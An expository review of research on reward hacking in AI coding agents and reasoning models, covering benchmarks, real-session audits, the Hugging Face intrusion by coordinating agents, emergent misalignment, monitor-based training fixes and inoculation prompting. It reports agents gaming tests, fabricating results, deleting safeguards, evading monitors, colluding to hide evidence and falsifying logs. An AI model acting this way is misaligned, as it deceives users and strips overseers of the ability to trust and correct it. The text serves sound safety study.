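For large programs, researchers can measure the gap between tests the agent sees and tests it doesn't. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, set 30 tasks, ranging from a small program that reads data files to a complete operating-system kernel. The visible tests check one feature at a time, while the hidden ones combine features, as a user would. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables and grouping rows separately, and a hidden test might do both in one query. If $s_{\text{val}}$ and $s_{\text{test}}$ are the shares of visible and hidden tests passed, the measure is

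$$\Delta = s_{\text{val}} - s_{\text{test}}$$

Nearly every agent passed almost all the visible tests, but the gaps were large. Claude Code's gap averaged 43 to 48 percentage points, depending on how the researchers organised its repeated attempts. The worst gaps grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in a program's lines of code, and more attempts did not reliably close them.

Zhao and colleagues call all of this reward hacking, but that label is too broad. Some cases clearly qualify, including a 2,900-line "compiler" that had simply memorised the test inputs. But an honest programmer who builds each feature correctly and makes mistakes in connecting them will also pass the visible tests and fail the hidden ones. A reference program passes both sets, which proves that the hidden tests are fair, but doesn't prove that an agent cheated if it fails them. The gap between visible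 and hidden test results is a good measure of how far a passing test report can mislead a customer, but weaker evidence of how the agent behaved.

### Reading real sessions

All these tasks are artificial, and a model may behave differently in what looks like a test. The research group Transluce therefore examined 8,600 sessions in which people used coding agents for their own work. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (August 2026), it looked for overselling, where the agent makes its work sound more complete or better tested than it is, and monitor evasion, where the agent weakens a check or review without permission. A language model judged each session, and a second challenged every case the first had called severe.

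Among sessions from a public dataset, 1.8% contained severe overselling and 1.9% contained severe monitor evasion. In one session, a faulty tool returned 16 empty replies when the agent tried to ask the user questions. The agent invented an answer each time and saved it as the user's decision. In another, a safeguard stopped an agent from editing code directly, and the agent deleted the safeguard's trigger.

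Almost half of the severe monitor evasion came from one person's sessions, possibly because that person had set unusually explicit review rules for agents to break. The 2% rates therefore may not apply to other groups of users. The review also can't be used to rank models, since people give different models different work, and it is poor at detecting what an agent left undone without saying so. It doesn't measure reward hacking directly, but both behaviours make failed or unchecked work look successful.

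### What reasoning training changes

Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, tested whether the reinforcement learning that teaches models to reason also makes them cheat more. They built eight settings, five of which involve no coding.

| Setting | What counts as gaming |
|---|---|
| Customer service | Withholding a link for rating the service more often from angry customers than from friendly ones |
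| Email assistant | Hiding an email that recommends a replacement for the assistant more often than one about replacing a different tool |
| Sales | Recording an invalid sale to reach a quota |
| Quiz | Choosing a wrong answer that the prompt says will score highly |
| Choice of action | Choosing a misaligned action because it earns a high reward |
| Data entry (coding) | Inventing an answer to a task whose description is missing |
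| Easy programming (coding) | Passing every test, including an incorrect one |
| Hard programming (coding) | The same, on harder problems |

Every leading model tested gamed the task at least some of the time in most settings. Grok 4 did so most, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 least. Rankings like this depend heavily on the tasks, since Claude Sonnet 3.7 also had one of the highest cheating rates on *ImpossibleBench*, at 70%, and hacked unusually often on *EvilGenie*. The customer-service and email scores are also biased slightly upward. Each is the difference between two rates, with negative differences counted as zero, so a model whose underlying rates are equal can get a small positive score by chance.

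To isolate the effect of reasoning training, the researchers compared four pairs of open models in which developers had trained the second model from the first. Gaming rose in every pair, by 32% to 170% in relative terms, so a rate of 10% would rise to between 13% and 27%. The smallest rise was for Olmo 3, whose starting version had already learned from other models' written reasoning. DeepSeek's R1 gamed 56% more than its predecessor, V3. Across the four pairs, the rise averaged 301% in the coding settings, roughly a quadrupling, and 43% in the others.

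The larger rise in hacking on coding tasks would be expected if models had learned to cheat on similar tasks in training. But Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues could not see what the training had rewarded, so they can't rule out that reasoning about tasks in general leads models to notice loopholes. Greater skill also explains some of the rise. Before reasoning training, models had more trouble making progress in settings such as data entry, so they had fewer chances to hack.

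Thaman found a far larger difference between V3, at 0.6%, and another DeepSeek model, R1-Zero, at 13.9%. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model that V3 also started from. Thaman acknowledges that the two models differ in all their training after the base model, not only in reinforcement learning.

In the train-puzzle experiment by Helff and colleagues, only the model whose grader could be fooled learned the shortcut. This suggests that reasoning training may increase cheating mainly where its graders reward it, a narrower claim than Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues' conclusion that gaming is "a fundamental challenge arising from RL reasoning training". Flawed graders would be easier to fix than a fault in the training method.

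Letting a finished model reason for longer affects gaming much less than training it to reason does. All six models that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested gamed more at high reasoning effort than at low effort, but for three of them the difference was within the margin of error. Every model had at least one setting where more reasoning reduced gaming. The two Claude models gamed at least as much with no reasoning as at any other level.

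### Telling a model not to cheat

In 2025, METR tested whether adding text to the prompt would stop o3 from cheating. It chose a task on which o3 often cheated, added a different sentence or paragraph to each version of the prompt, and ran each version 20 times. Rogero reproduces the results.

| Addition to the prompt | Runs in which o3 planned a hack |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the task's designer probably intended | 95% |
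| Please do not cheat | 80% |
| Please do not reward hack | 70% |
| The work will help researchers fight Alzheimer's, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

With 20 runs, a difference of 10 points is only two runs, so the table doesn't show that any of these instructions helped or that the first one backfired. It does show that none of them came close to stopping the behaviour on this task. After o3 had planned one such hack, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention. It answered "no" every time, so ignorance of that intention doesn't explain the behaviour. Human testers had a financial incentive to score well on METR's tasks, yet METR knows of only one who cheated in a comparable way. People did have other ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late.

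The task was also an extreme case. Across METR's broader collection of software tasks, o3 hacked in only 0.7% of runs. It hacked more than 43 times as often on a set of research-engineering tasks, perhaps because those tasks were harder or because it could read the whole scoring program.

More specific instructions can reduce cheating much more. On the short problems in *ImpossibleBench*, GPT-5 cheated more than 85% of the time when the prompt only told it to follow the description and leave the tests alone. A stricter prompt told the model to stop and explain if it found a faulty test, and not to force the code to pass. GPT-5's cheating rate was 92% with the loosest prompt and 1% with this one. The strict prompt also cut o3's rate to 33%. On tasks from real software projects, however, a similar change cut GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%, and Claude Opus 4.1's from 55% to 50%.

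Offering the model an official way to give up helped more on those tasks. When Zhong and colleagues let models end the session by flagging a faulty task for a person, GPT-5's rate of gaming fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found a similar split between models in their settings with impossible tasks. This option greatly reduced gaming by models from OpenAI and xAI, the maker of Grok, but made no difference or slightly increased gaming by the other models. It worked best in data entry, where the rate fell below 3% for every model except Grok 4, whose rate was 7%.

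Telling models not to use the particular exploit available in each setting reduced gaming for every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose rate was already low. It nearly eliminated invalid sales but made little difference in the two programming settings. A designer who can name the exploit in advance can usually remove it instead, so this test probably overstates how much instructions can help in practice. The more general request for valid results in *BAITBENCH* reduced hacking by only 6.2 points. On this evidence, the best instruction tells the model what to do when it can't succeed honestly, and it works better for some companies' models than for others.

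### Do more capable models hack more?

Studies disagree on whether newer and more capable models cheat more. Zhong and colleagues found that more capable models generally cheated more, although newer Claude models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7. Gabor and colleagues found no clear trend over time across all models, but cheating fell among Anthropic's reasoning models. According to Rogero, an audit by the coding company Cursor found more hacking in more capable models, except among OpenAI's GPT models. Zhao and colleagues found higher hacking scores for weaker models, but their scores also count honest mistakes, which weaker models make more often. Their result is therefore poor evidence that capability reduces cheating.

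Capability alone does not determine how often a model exploits loopholes. In Thaman's benchmark, Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 completed nearly the same share of tasks (88.5% and 87.9%), but Opus 4.5 exploited a loophole in none of its runs, while o3 did so in 11.8%. The difference must come largely from how the companies trained them.

Task difficulty also affects how often models exploit loopholes. Thaman made versions of each task that took about twice as many steps to complete honestly but had the same loopholes. The exploit rate rose for all 13 models.

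| Model | Standard tasks | Harder tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

The increases for the two Claude models are too small to be reliable individually, but the consistent direction is convincing. This pattern also helps to explain the disagreement. A more capable model can do more tasks honestly, so it has less need to cheat on a fixed benchmark. But people then give it harder work, and it can find exploits that a weaker model would miss. Gabor and colleagues similarly suggest that the fall they observed may mean only that hacking has moved to harder tasks.

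Results from 2026 show that reward hacking persists in much stronger models. Rogero reports METR's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to hack in about 80% of attempts at an early version of MirrorCode, a coding benchmark. The Cursor audit examined 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 on another benchmark and attributed 63% of the model's successes to retrieving a known solution. Futurism's *Rogue's Gallery* describes an Anthropic agent that used a loophole its instructions had forbidden.

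METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software. The cheating made it impossible to measure the model's ability properly. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. Sol's horizon was about 11 hours if cheats counted as failures and over 270 hours if they counted as successes. Excluding the cheats gave an estimate of 71 hours, with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400 hours. According to R&D World, OpenAI also acknowledges in its system card, the safety report that accompanies a release, that the model cheated on tasks and fabricated research results.

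METR was somewhat reassured that this behaviour was so obvious, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse behaviour. But it warned that a later model with far fewer visible faults might have learned to hide them. There were already some signs of this. Sol reasoned a good deal about the test environment, and the incidents OpenAI reported to METR included attempts to tell another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. If a later model cheats less on a test it recognises as a test, that will be weak evidence of improvement.

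### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published its own account and let three outside researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spend six days at the company examining the incident. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), covers the attack but not the events in training that came before it.

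OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity benchmark, each meant to work alone. Mistakes in the benchmark made some of the tasks impossible. Agents looking for a way to cheat discovered that they could leave messages for one another, and about 1,200 eventually used this improvised message board. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and some agents assigned work to others. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

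The agents' main aim seems to have been to find out how the benchmark's scoring program worked, not to steal a list of answers. They had already found a way to produce the answers, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. According to METR, OpenAI had not set up that check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

Many of the agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue", according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). Investigators found only a handful that considered alerting OpenAI, and none that alerted it.

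According to Rogero's summary of OpenAI's earlier account, the company's training was part of the cause. For more than two months, OpenAI's models had exploited an internal system, first to exchange messages and later to gain administrator control. OpenAI noticed only when the system crashed in early July. It removed the models' access, repaired the faults and continued training. Rogero argues that training had by then reinforced cooperative hacking. This is plausible, but METR can't confirm it because its investigation did not cover those months.

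The incident shows how far cheating can go, but not how often it happens. The agents on the message board were a small minority of those launched, and many found it because they were already looking for ways to cheat. The records are also imperfect. Agents had researched ways to falsify the logs of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts that METR checked contained small falsifications. Some activity was missing from the data, and there was so much data that the investigators relied heavily on AI agents they describe as often unreliable.

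### How cheating spreads between agents

The remark about peers raises the question of whether agents cheat because they see others do it, and the message board offers some evidence. More than 50 agents joined it within a few hours of the first message, according to METR, and over time most messages came to be about ways to cheat. By the afternoon of 11 July, the vast majority of agents then using the board were taking part in the attack. One agent sent out hundreds of assignments, and the agents that accepted them often passed on parts of the work. In a random sample of 30 agents' runs, nine had received work that traced back to that agent. Some agents risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to gain information for the group.

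METR concludes that the agents reached milestones together that none could have reached alone. But we can't tell from the incident how many of them would have cheated without the others' example, because many agents on the board faced impossible tasks as well as seeing each other's messages. Separating the two causes would take an experiment in which agents attempt the same task with and without a cheating teammate.

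Most of the benchmarks above test one agent at a time, so their rates may underestimate cheating in teams. If one agent in 100 cheats when working alone, a team of 50 independent agents has a 39% chance of including at least one that cheats, and the others may then copy it. Designers who plan to use agents in teams should test them in teams, including some with a teammate that cheats.

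## Correcting a model that has learned to hack its reward

When tests show that a model hacks its reward, the developer has to decide how much of the training to repair. Fixing the grader may be enough if the model has only learned one trick for one grader, but the developer has to repair more of the training if learning that trick has also changed the model's behaviour elsewhere.

### What else a model learns when it learns to hack

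Evidence that hacking can spread into other misbehaviour comes mainly from Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, which Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues published in November 2025. They told a model about several ways to fool a grader, either in its prompt or by training it on invented documents describing them. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training, where those tricks worked. One trick was to end the program with a success signal before any test could fail.

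The model learned to hack its reward and, according to Rogero, also became far more likely to deceive, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Researchers call this spread from a narrow fault to broad misbehaviour "emergent misalignment".

Anthropic next trained the model on human preferences, using prompts that resembled ordinary chats. As Dubiński, Betley and colleagues recount in *Conditional misalignment* (2026), misbehaviour fell to zero in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of the misbehaviour remained on some agentic tests, in which the model acts through tools. They suggest that training changes both a model's general tendencies and its habits in particular contexts. If so, preference training on chats would correct the general tendencies but leave habits that appear only when the model works on tasks like the original coding ones.

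Other experiments support a link between narrow faults and broad ones. In *School of Reward Hacks*, Taylor, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained models on over a thousand examples of harmless hacking on tasks such as writing poems and simple functions. The models went on to hack in new ways, and some became more broadly misaligned. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found that reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers also caused broader misalignment, and that the effect was stronger in models without safety training.

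But learning to hack does not always lead to wider misalignment. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) repeated Anthropic's experiment with open models at the UK AI Security Institute. The models learned to hack fairly consistently, but wider misalignment was less consistent. One 7-billion-parameter model misbehaved 65% of the time on a test of whether it would frame a colleague, and that test accounted for 10.8 points of its 12.8% average over six tests. In two of the four models, the invented documents about hacks raised misalignment before any reinforcement learning, an effect Anthropic had not seen. Some of the misalignment that researchers attribute to hacking may therefore come from training on documents about hacks.

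In *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment*, Yudelson and Ivanov (2026) left out the documents and used reinforcement learning alone. Their two models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, discovered many hacks. GPT-OSS, for example, replaced the program that ran its commands with one that always reported success. Yet both models scored about zero on Anthropic's six tests, except that Kimi sometimes disrupted monitoring, as it had before training. The researchers could still make both models misaligned by training them to imitate harmful examples. They suspect that the documents lead a model to see hacking as a single, malicious trait, whereas their models learned a collection of separate tricks. They also acknowledge that their training may have been too weak.

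Models also differ in their tendency to hack. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit. Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters learned to hack very slowly under reinforcement learning, if at all, unless the prompt asked them to look for exploits. The researchers also trained models on examples of 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on the other 13. When asked to hack, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35% of the new exploits. When not asked, GPT-OSS still used exploits in about 25% of cases and Qwen in fewer than 5%.

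Yet an even smaller Qwen 3 model learned to hack within about 100 training steps in *Steering RL Training*, a December 2025 study. The exploit was easy to find by chance because the prompt named the function that ran the tests and the model could overwrite it. Low rates of hacking in one environment are therefore weak evidence that a model won't hack in another.

### Closing the loophole and retraining

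The first step is to fix the grader. In *Steering RL Training*, the model hacked on about 79% of test problems after training with the loophole open, and on almost none after the same training with it closed. But this comparison started from a model that had not yet learned to hack. Once a model has learned, closing the loophole removes the reward for that hack but does not undo what earlier rewards reinforced.

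OpenAI ran into this danger before the attack on Hugging Face. Rogero reports that within days of the company patching an internal system its models had exploited, the models had found a new way to pass messages through it, and that the attack followed shortly afterwards. Returning to a version saved before the hacking began is probably safer than continuing to train the hacked model, though it means repeating the lost training.

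A developer who adds examples of good behaviour to avoid that drawback may still leave some misalignment in place. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user, which made it misaligned on unrelated questions. After they trained it further on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless chat, misaligned answers almost disappeared in ordinary tests. But when a prompt asked for the answer in the form of Python code, 0.41% of answers were still misaligned, compared with none from the original model.

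Mixing the good examples with the bad ones worked much worse. With 20% insecure code in the mixture, the model gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time in ordinary tests but 22.3% of the time with the Python prompt. On these figures, good examples are more useful after the harmful training than during it, although the two repairs look equally successful in ordinary tests.

### Removing or penalising hacked answers

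If a developer can't find or close some loopholes, they can use a monitor to flag hacked answers during training. The training program then either drops the flagged answers or penalises them. *Steering RL Training* compared the two methods with a perfect monitor. Hacking stayed at about 0% with the penalty but gradually rose to 0.9% when the program dropped flagged answers. Some answers solved the problem correctly but also tried to overwrite the tests. These were not full hacks, so they stayed in the training data, and attempts to overwrite the tests became more common.

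Azarbal and colleagues (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, found a stronger version of this effect. They used a prompt that encouraged hacking, kept only the 146 answers without hacks, and trained models on them with the prompt removed. GPT-4o then hacked more than before. Half of the examples discussed the tests in their reasoning, and 32% included a stated intention to pass them, so the training had apparently reinforced thoughts about the tests along with the honest answers. GPT-4.1, which already hacked often, did so less after the same training, though still more than after ordinary training on honest answers.

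Real monitors also make mistakes. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, a November study, tested how much these matter. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model in three settings:

- **Coding.** The model could overwrite the function that ran the tests.
- **Medical chat.** An answer that matched a doctor's earned 1, and one that agreed with the patient's mistaken diagnosis earned 0.5.
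- **Biographies.** The reward counted facts as well as checking their accuracy, so the model could gain by inventing a large number of them.

Two kinds of monitor were used: a probe, a small network that reads the model's internal activity, and a language-model judge, which reads its answers. When the only response to a flagged answer was a penalty, most of the ten runs in the coding setting still ended in hacking. Penalising a model for behaviour that a monitor detects can teach it to hide that behaviour instead of stopping.

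The rewards in the coding setting show how accurate a monitor has to be. Code that compiles earns 0.5, passing the tests earns another 3, and a flagged answer loses 3. Suppose the monitor classifies a fraction $a$ of answers correctly and the model can honestly solve a fraction $s$ of the problems. The expected rewards are

$$R_{\text{hack}} = 3.5 - 3a, \qquad R_{\text{honest}} = 0.5 + 3s - 3(1-a)$$

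Honest work earns more reward than hacking when the monitor's accuracy, $a$, is greater than $1 - s/2$, where $s$ is the solve rate. With $a$ at 0.9 and $s$ at 0.35, hacking earns 0.8 and honest work earns 1.25, which matches Wong's figures. At that solve rate, the monitor has to be right more than 82.5% of the time.

The calculation assumes that the monitor's mistakes are random. Wong and colleagues simulated such monitors by flipping some of the correct labels. Simulated monitors with 70% and 90% accuracy worked at least as well as real monitors that were equally or more accurate before training. A real monitor's mistakes follow patterns, so the model can learn which hacks the monitor tends to miss.

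### Setting the threshold and choosing the judge

A monitor usually gives each answer a score, and the developer chooses a threshold for acting on it. A lower threshold catches more hacks but also flags more honest answers. Wong and colleagues tried probe thresholds that wrongly flagged 1%, 5% and 10% of honest answers in a validation set, and penalties of 0.5, 1 and 2 times the reward for a correct answer. Light or infrequent penalties did not stop the hacking at all. Stricter monitoring did more, but a heavy penalty could outweigh the reward for correct answers. When the penalty rose in proportion to the probe's score and had double weight, 40% of runs degenerated into wrong answers that earned a good score from the probe.

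Wong and colleagues therefore recommend a low threshold for flagging answers and, when the monitor is a probe, dropping the flagged answers. Dropping them gave the model no incentive to change its internal activity to avoid the probe, although the model could still exploit mistakes the probe already made. Dropping flagged answers brought no benefit when the monitor was a judge.

Capability mattered more for judges. Four judges did about equally well on a test before training, but the stronger ones lost less accuracy as the model adapted. Models trained under GLM 5.1 ended up solving 19.4% of test problems, compared with 12.7% under Qwen3 235B. Under the Qwen judge, the share of hacks that came with an explanation after the code rose from 5% to 29%, and judges were more likely to miss these hacks. Asking the judge to reason first helped Qwen but made GLM less accurate.

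A second judge may not be an independent check. In three runs, the Qwen judge's accuracy fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three other judges that the model had never trained against fell by 30% to 34%. A developer should test a judge on answers from late in training, some of them labelled by people or a reliable program.

In the other two settings, medical chat and biographies, the researchers used lower thresholds and easier problems, along with either a stronger judge or a probe. When they used the probe, they dropped the answers it flagged. In medical chat, either monitor cut hacking by about 23 percentage points, back to the level of a model trained without the loophole. For biographies, the judge cut it by 86 points but the probe by only 9. The probe had caught 68% of hacks in its own training data but only about 30% of those that emerged later. These results all come from one small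 model that answered without written reasoning, and the researchers already knew about the loopholes.

### Mixing in easier problems

Hard problems encourage hacking because honest attempts rarely earn a reward. Wong and colleagues replaced some of their coding problems with easier ones, which raised the model's starting success rate from 20% to 49%. Without a monitor, 60% of runs on the easier set ended in hacking, compared with 100% on the hard set. Hacking also started about 70 steps later on average.

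The likely reason is that honest successes reduce how strongly training reinforces the hack. When a hack is the only success in a group of 16 attempts, as in the graphics-processor project, its reward is almost four standard deviations above the group average. If eight honest attempts also succeed, its reward is only 0.9 standard deviations above average, and training reinforces each honest success just as strongly. A higher honest success rate also makes a penalty easier to set. When the model can solve half the problems, the monitor in the earlier example has to be right only 75% of the time.

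To check whether easier problems only delay the hacking, the researchers doubled the length of the easy runs to 800 steps, which made little difference. Models trained on the easier set also solved about 4 percentage points more of the same test problems, even among runs that hacked. But the change is not a reliable fix by itself, because more than half of the unmonitored runs still hacked, and it slightly weakened the probe's effect in the biography setting.

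### Telling the model that the hack is allowed

Inoculation prompting leaves the grader alone and changes the instructions, so that the hack becomes what the model was asked to do. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, describe the method:

1. Write several instructions that request the unwanted behaviour, such as code that passes only the test shown.
2. Try each on the model before training, and choose the one that produces the behaviour most often.
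3. Add that instruction to the training prompts.
4. Leave it out when the model is in use.

One explanation is that the instruction leaves the model with less to learn. If the model would hack 1% of the time on an ordinary prompt, an example of hacking has a training loss of $-\ln 0.01$, or 4.6. If the instruction raises the probability to 80%, the loss is only 0.22, so there is much less pressure to change the model's general behaviour. MacDiarmid and colleagues propose another explanation for the wider misalignment, which is that a model learns from its original training text that cheating goes with other bad conduct, and that permission to cheat breaks this association.

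Wichers and colleagues tested the method on models that learned by imitating four kinds of flawed examples: hacked code, restaurant reviews with a misleading pattern, flattery and abusive replies. In all four settings, well-chosen instructions reduced the unwanted behaviour and mostly preserved the useful skill. Instructions that produced more of the behaviour before training generally worked better, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.90. This fits the first explanation, but wording could matter a great deal. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced flattery much more than the same sentence beginning with "Respond". According to Anthropic's summary, longer training weakened the effect in some cases.

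The results under reinforcement learning are more mixed, partly because researchers measured different things. Dubiński and colleagues report that inoculation cut wider misalignment by 75% to 90% in Anthropic's experiment, and that the company has begun using it to train Claude. That figure does not measure how often the model still hacked. In *Countdown-Code*, two models hacked almost all the time during training but almost never after the instruction was removed. In *Steering RL Training*, some inoculated runs hacked little while others learned the hack almost completely, and the instruction that best prevented hacking also reduced coding ability the most. Golechha and colleagues found no clear reduction in wider misalignment, and inoculated models had the highest rates of misalignment on two of their tests.

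Instead of permitting hacking, Yudelson and Ivanov told their models during training that it was a sign of a "broken, misaligned model". The models stopped hacking briefly and then resumed, but did not become more broadly misaligned. A prohibition might have been expected to cause such misalignment if permission protects a model by changing how it interprets the hack.

Azarbal describes a related method called recontextualisation, which samples answers under a prompt that discourages misbehaviour, then trains the model on those answers as if they had come from a prompt that allowed it. This reverses the set-up that made GPT-4o hack more after training on honest answers.

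### Cues that bring the misbehaviour back

An inoculated model may have learned to misbehave only when its input contains cues that resemble its training. Dubiński and colleagues found cues that triggered misbehaviour after every repair they tested. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers to a standard set of questions.

| Training | Cue | Without cue | With cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code mixed with harmless chat | Request for the answer as Python code | Below 0.4 | 22.3 |
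| GPT-4o, insecure code followed by 10,000 harmless chats | The same | Near 0 | 0.41 |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code that the user requested for teaching | Statement that the answer is for a class | Near 0 | 7.1 |
| GPT-4.1, answers matching Hitler's biography, inoculated | The inoculation instruction | 6 | 13 |

The last case shows how unpredictable the cues can be. The inoculation instruction was "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without inoculation, the trained model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time. Inoculated models almost never did, except in one run in ten where the method failed. With the instruction restored, they did so nearly every time, and many did so even when told "Never adopt any unexpected characters". With a different inoculation instruction, only cues worded very much like it triggered the behaviour.

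*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports a similar relapse in a model inoculated earlier in training. The model's misalignment score rose from 0.21 to 0.51 when a prompt mentioned quarantine, and prompts that negated the original instruction often still triggered the behaviour.

These experiments may overstate the danger for a model trained as Anthropic's was. Most used examples that were written by another model and contained no reasoning, whereas reinforcement learning uses the model's own answers, which now usually include reasoning. After GPT-4.1 trained on its own deliberately wrong trivia answers, 11.6% of its answers to prompts with the inoculation instruction were misaligned, compared with 21.6% after it trained on another model's wrong answers. In a test on DeepSeek-V3.1, including reasoning in the training examples lowered the rate from 6.3% to 3.1%. The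 experiments also used insecure code and a Nazi persona, which are more closely linked with malice than cheating on a test is. But Dubiński and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning, so their relapse rates and these reductions may not carry over to it.

Part of inoculation's apparent success may not depend on what the instruction says. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, found that training with a fixed prompt, even an arbitrary one, can tie what a model learns to that prompt, so useful skills can weaken along with the bad habit when the prompt is removed. As a simple countermeasure, they tested rewording the instruction from one example to the next. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) adds the instruction only to examples that contain the unwanted behaviour and gives the clean ones neutral, unrelated or opposite prompts, so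 the model is trained on good behaviour under many of the prompts that might otherwise become cues.

### How to judge a repair

A repaired model should first be tested on loopholes that weren't used in the repair. EleutherAI split its exploits into two sets of 13, which is a good pattern to follow because a model that has only unlearned the first set will still hack the second. One new environment isn't enough, because Yudelson and Ivanov's models hacked readily in some unfamiliar tasks but tried one idea and gave up in others. A model that doesn't hack in a single test could simply have given up early.

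The tests should also cover different kinds of work, including chat and long tasks with tools. Some prompts should deliberately resemble those used in training, with the same format and either the inoculation instruction or its opposite. A developer who knows which training examples were harmful can choose these cues sensibly, but Dubiński and colleagues point out that a developer without that knowledge is unlikely to guess them.

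A model's ability has to be measured with the loophole closed, since tests passed by hacking would otherwise count as skill. The best comparison is with a model that had the same training without the loophole, as in Wong's experiments. The simple probe penalty in those experiments left the model slightly worse at coding than before training, so it would have failed as a repair even if it had stopped the hacking.

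Finally, the whole repair needs repeating with different random seeds. In *Steering RL Training*, most runs either stopped hacking completely or rose to hacking rates of 40% to 60%, so an average over a few runs poorly predicts the next one. In that study's three runs of 200 steps, penalties from a probe eliminated hacking. Wong and colleagues later used ten runs of 400 steps and probes trained on data from other tasks, and most of their runs with a probe penalty learned to hack.

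## Choosing between reward maximisation and other objectives

A developer who keeps having to repair an agent's reward may consider a different kind of objective. Defenders of reward maximisation rely on two claims that are easy to confuse. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that any goal or purpose can be expressed as maximising the expected sum of a single number received over time. "Reward is enough" (2021), by David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton, claims that intelligence "can be understood as subserving the maximisation of reward".

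Either claim could be true without the other. Every goal might have a matching reward even if training on rewards never produced much intelligence, and training on a simple reward might produce a highly intelligent agent that pursues the wrong goal. Neither claim implies that a designer can find the right reward.

### Which goals a single reward can express

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly when the first claim holds. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories, meaning sequences of observations and actions, and between gambles on histories. They also restrict the reward to a Markov reward, which depends only on the agent's latest experience. Such a reward can express the goal if, and only if, the preferences meet five conditions:

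1. The person can compare any two prospects, even if only to be indifferent between them.
2. The preferences don't go round in circles. Someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
3. Mixing in the same alternative changes nothing. Someone who prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a ticket that might win an apple to one that might win a banana, if the odds and the other prize are the same.
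4. Every trade-off has a break-even point. If A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
5. Adding the same experience to the start of two histories multiplies the gap between them by a factor from 0 to 1, which depends only on that experience. It may shrink the gap but can't reverse it.

The first four conditions come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice. They guarantee that a reward exists, but that reward may depend on everything that has happened so far. The fifth lets the reward depend on the latest step alone. The factor in this condition acts as the discount factor, which may vary from step to step.

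Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, had already found small tasks that no Markov reward expresses. In one, an agent on a grid must always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. A similar task with two rooms is easy to check by hand. Suppose a robot alternates between rooms A and B and presses a red or a blue button in each. The designer wants a different colour in each room but doesn't mind which room gets which. If $a$ and $b$ are the rewards for each button in rooms A and B, the totals for one round are

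$$\text{allowed: } a_{\text{red}}+b_{\text{blue}},\ \ a_{\text{blue}}+b_{\text{red}} \qquad \text{forbidden: } a_{\text{red}}+b_{\text{red}},\ \ a_{\text{blue}}+b_{\text{blue}}$$

The total rewards of the two allowed policies add up to the same amount as those of the two forbidden policies, so the forbidden policies can't both score lower than the allowed ones. The task breaks Bowling's fifth condition because the better second choice is always the button that wasn't pressed first.

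This limitation matters little in practice. If the robot can remember its last button, a reward of 1 for changing colour solves the problem. A designer who is happy with either allowed policy can reward red in room A and blue in room B. A more important result for designers, also from Abel, is that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. A designer who doesn't know where the agent will operate may therefore have no correct Markov reward to write.

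Limits on average behaviour are another exception. Suppose a taxi company wants as much income as possible, provided that the chance of an accident stays at or below 1%. A slow plan earns 5 with no risk, and a fast plan earns 10 with a 2% risk, so the company prefers the slow plan. If a coin toss decides whether the taxi goes out, the fast plan's overall risk falls to 1%, and the company prefers the fast plan. This reversal breaks the third condition. A fine for each accident could be part of a single reward, but it would put a price on accidents rather than limit how likely they are.

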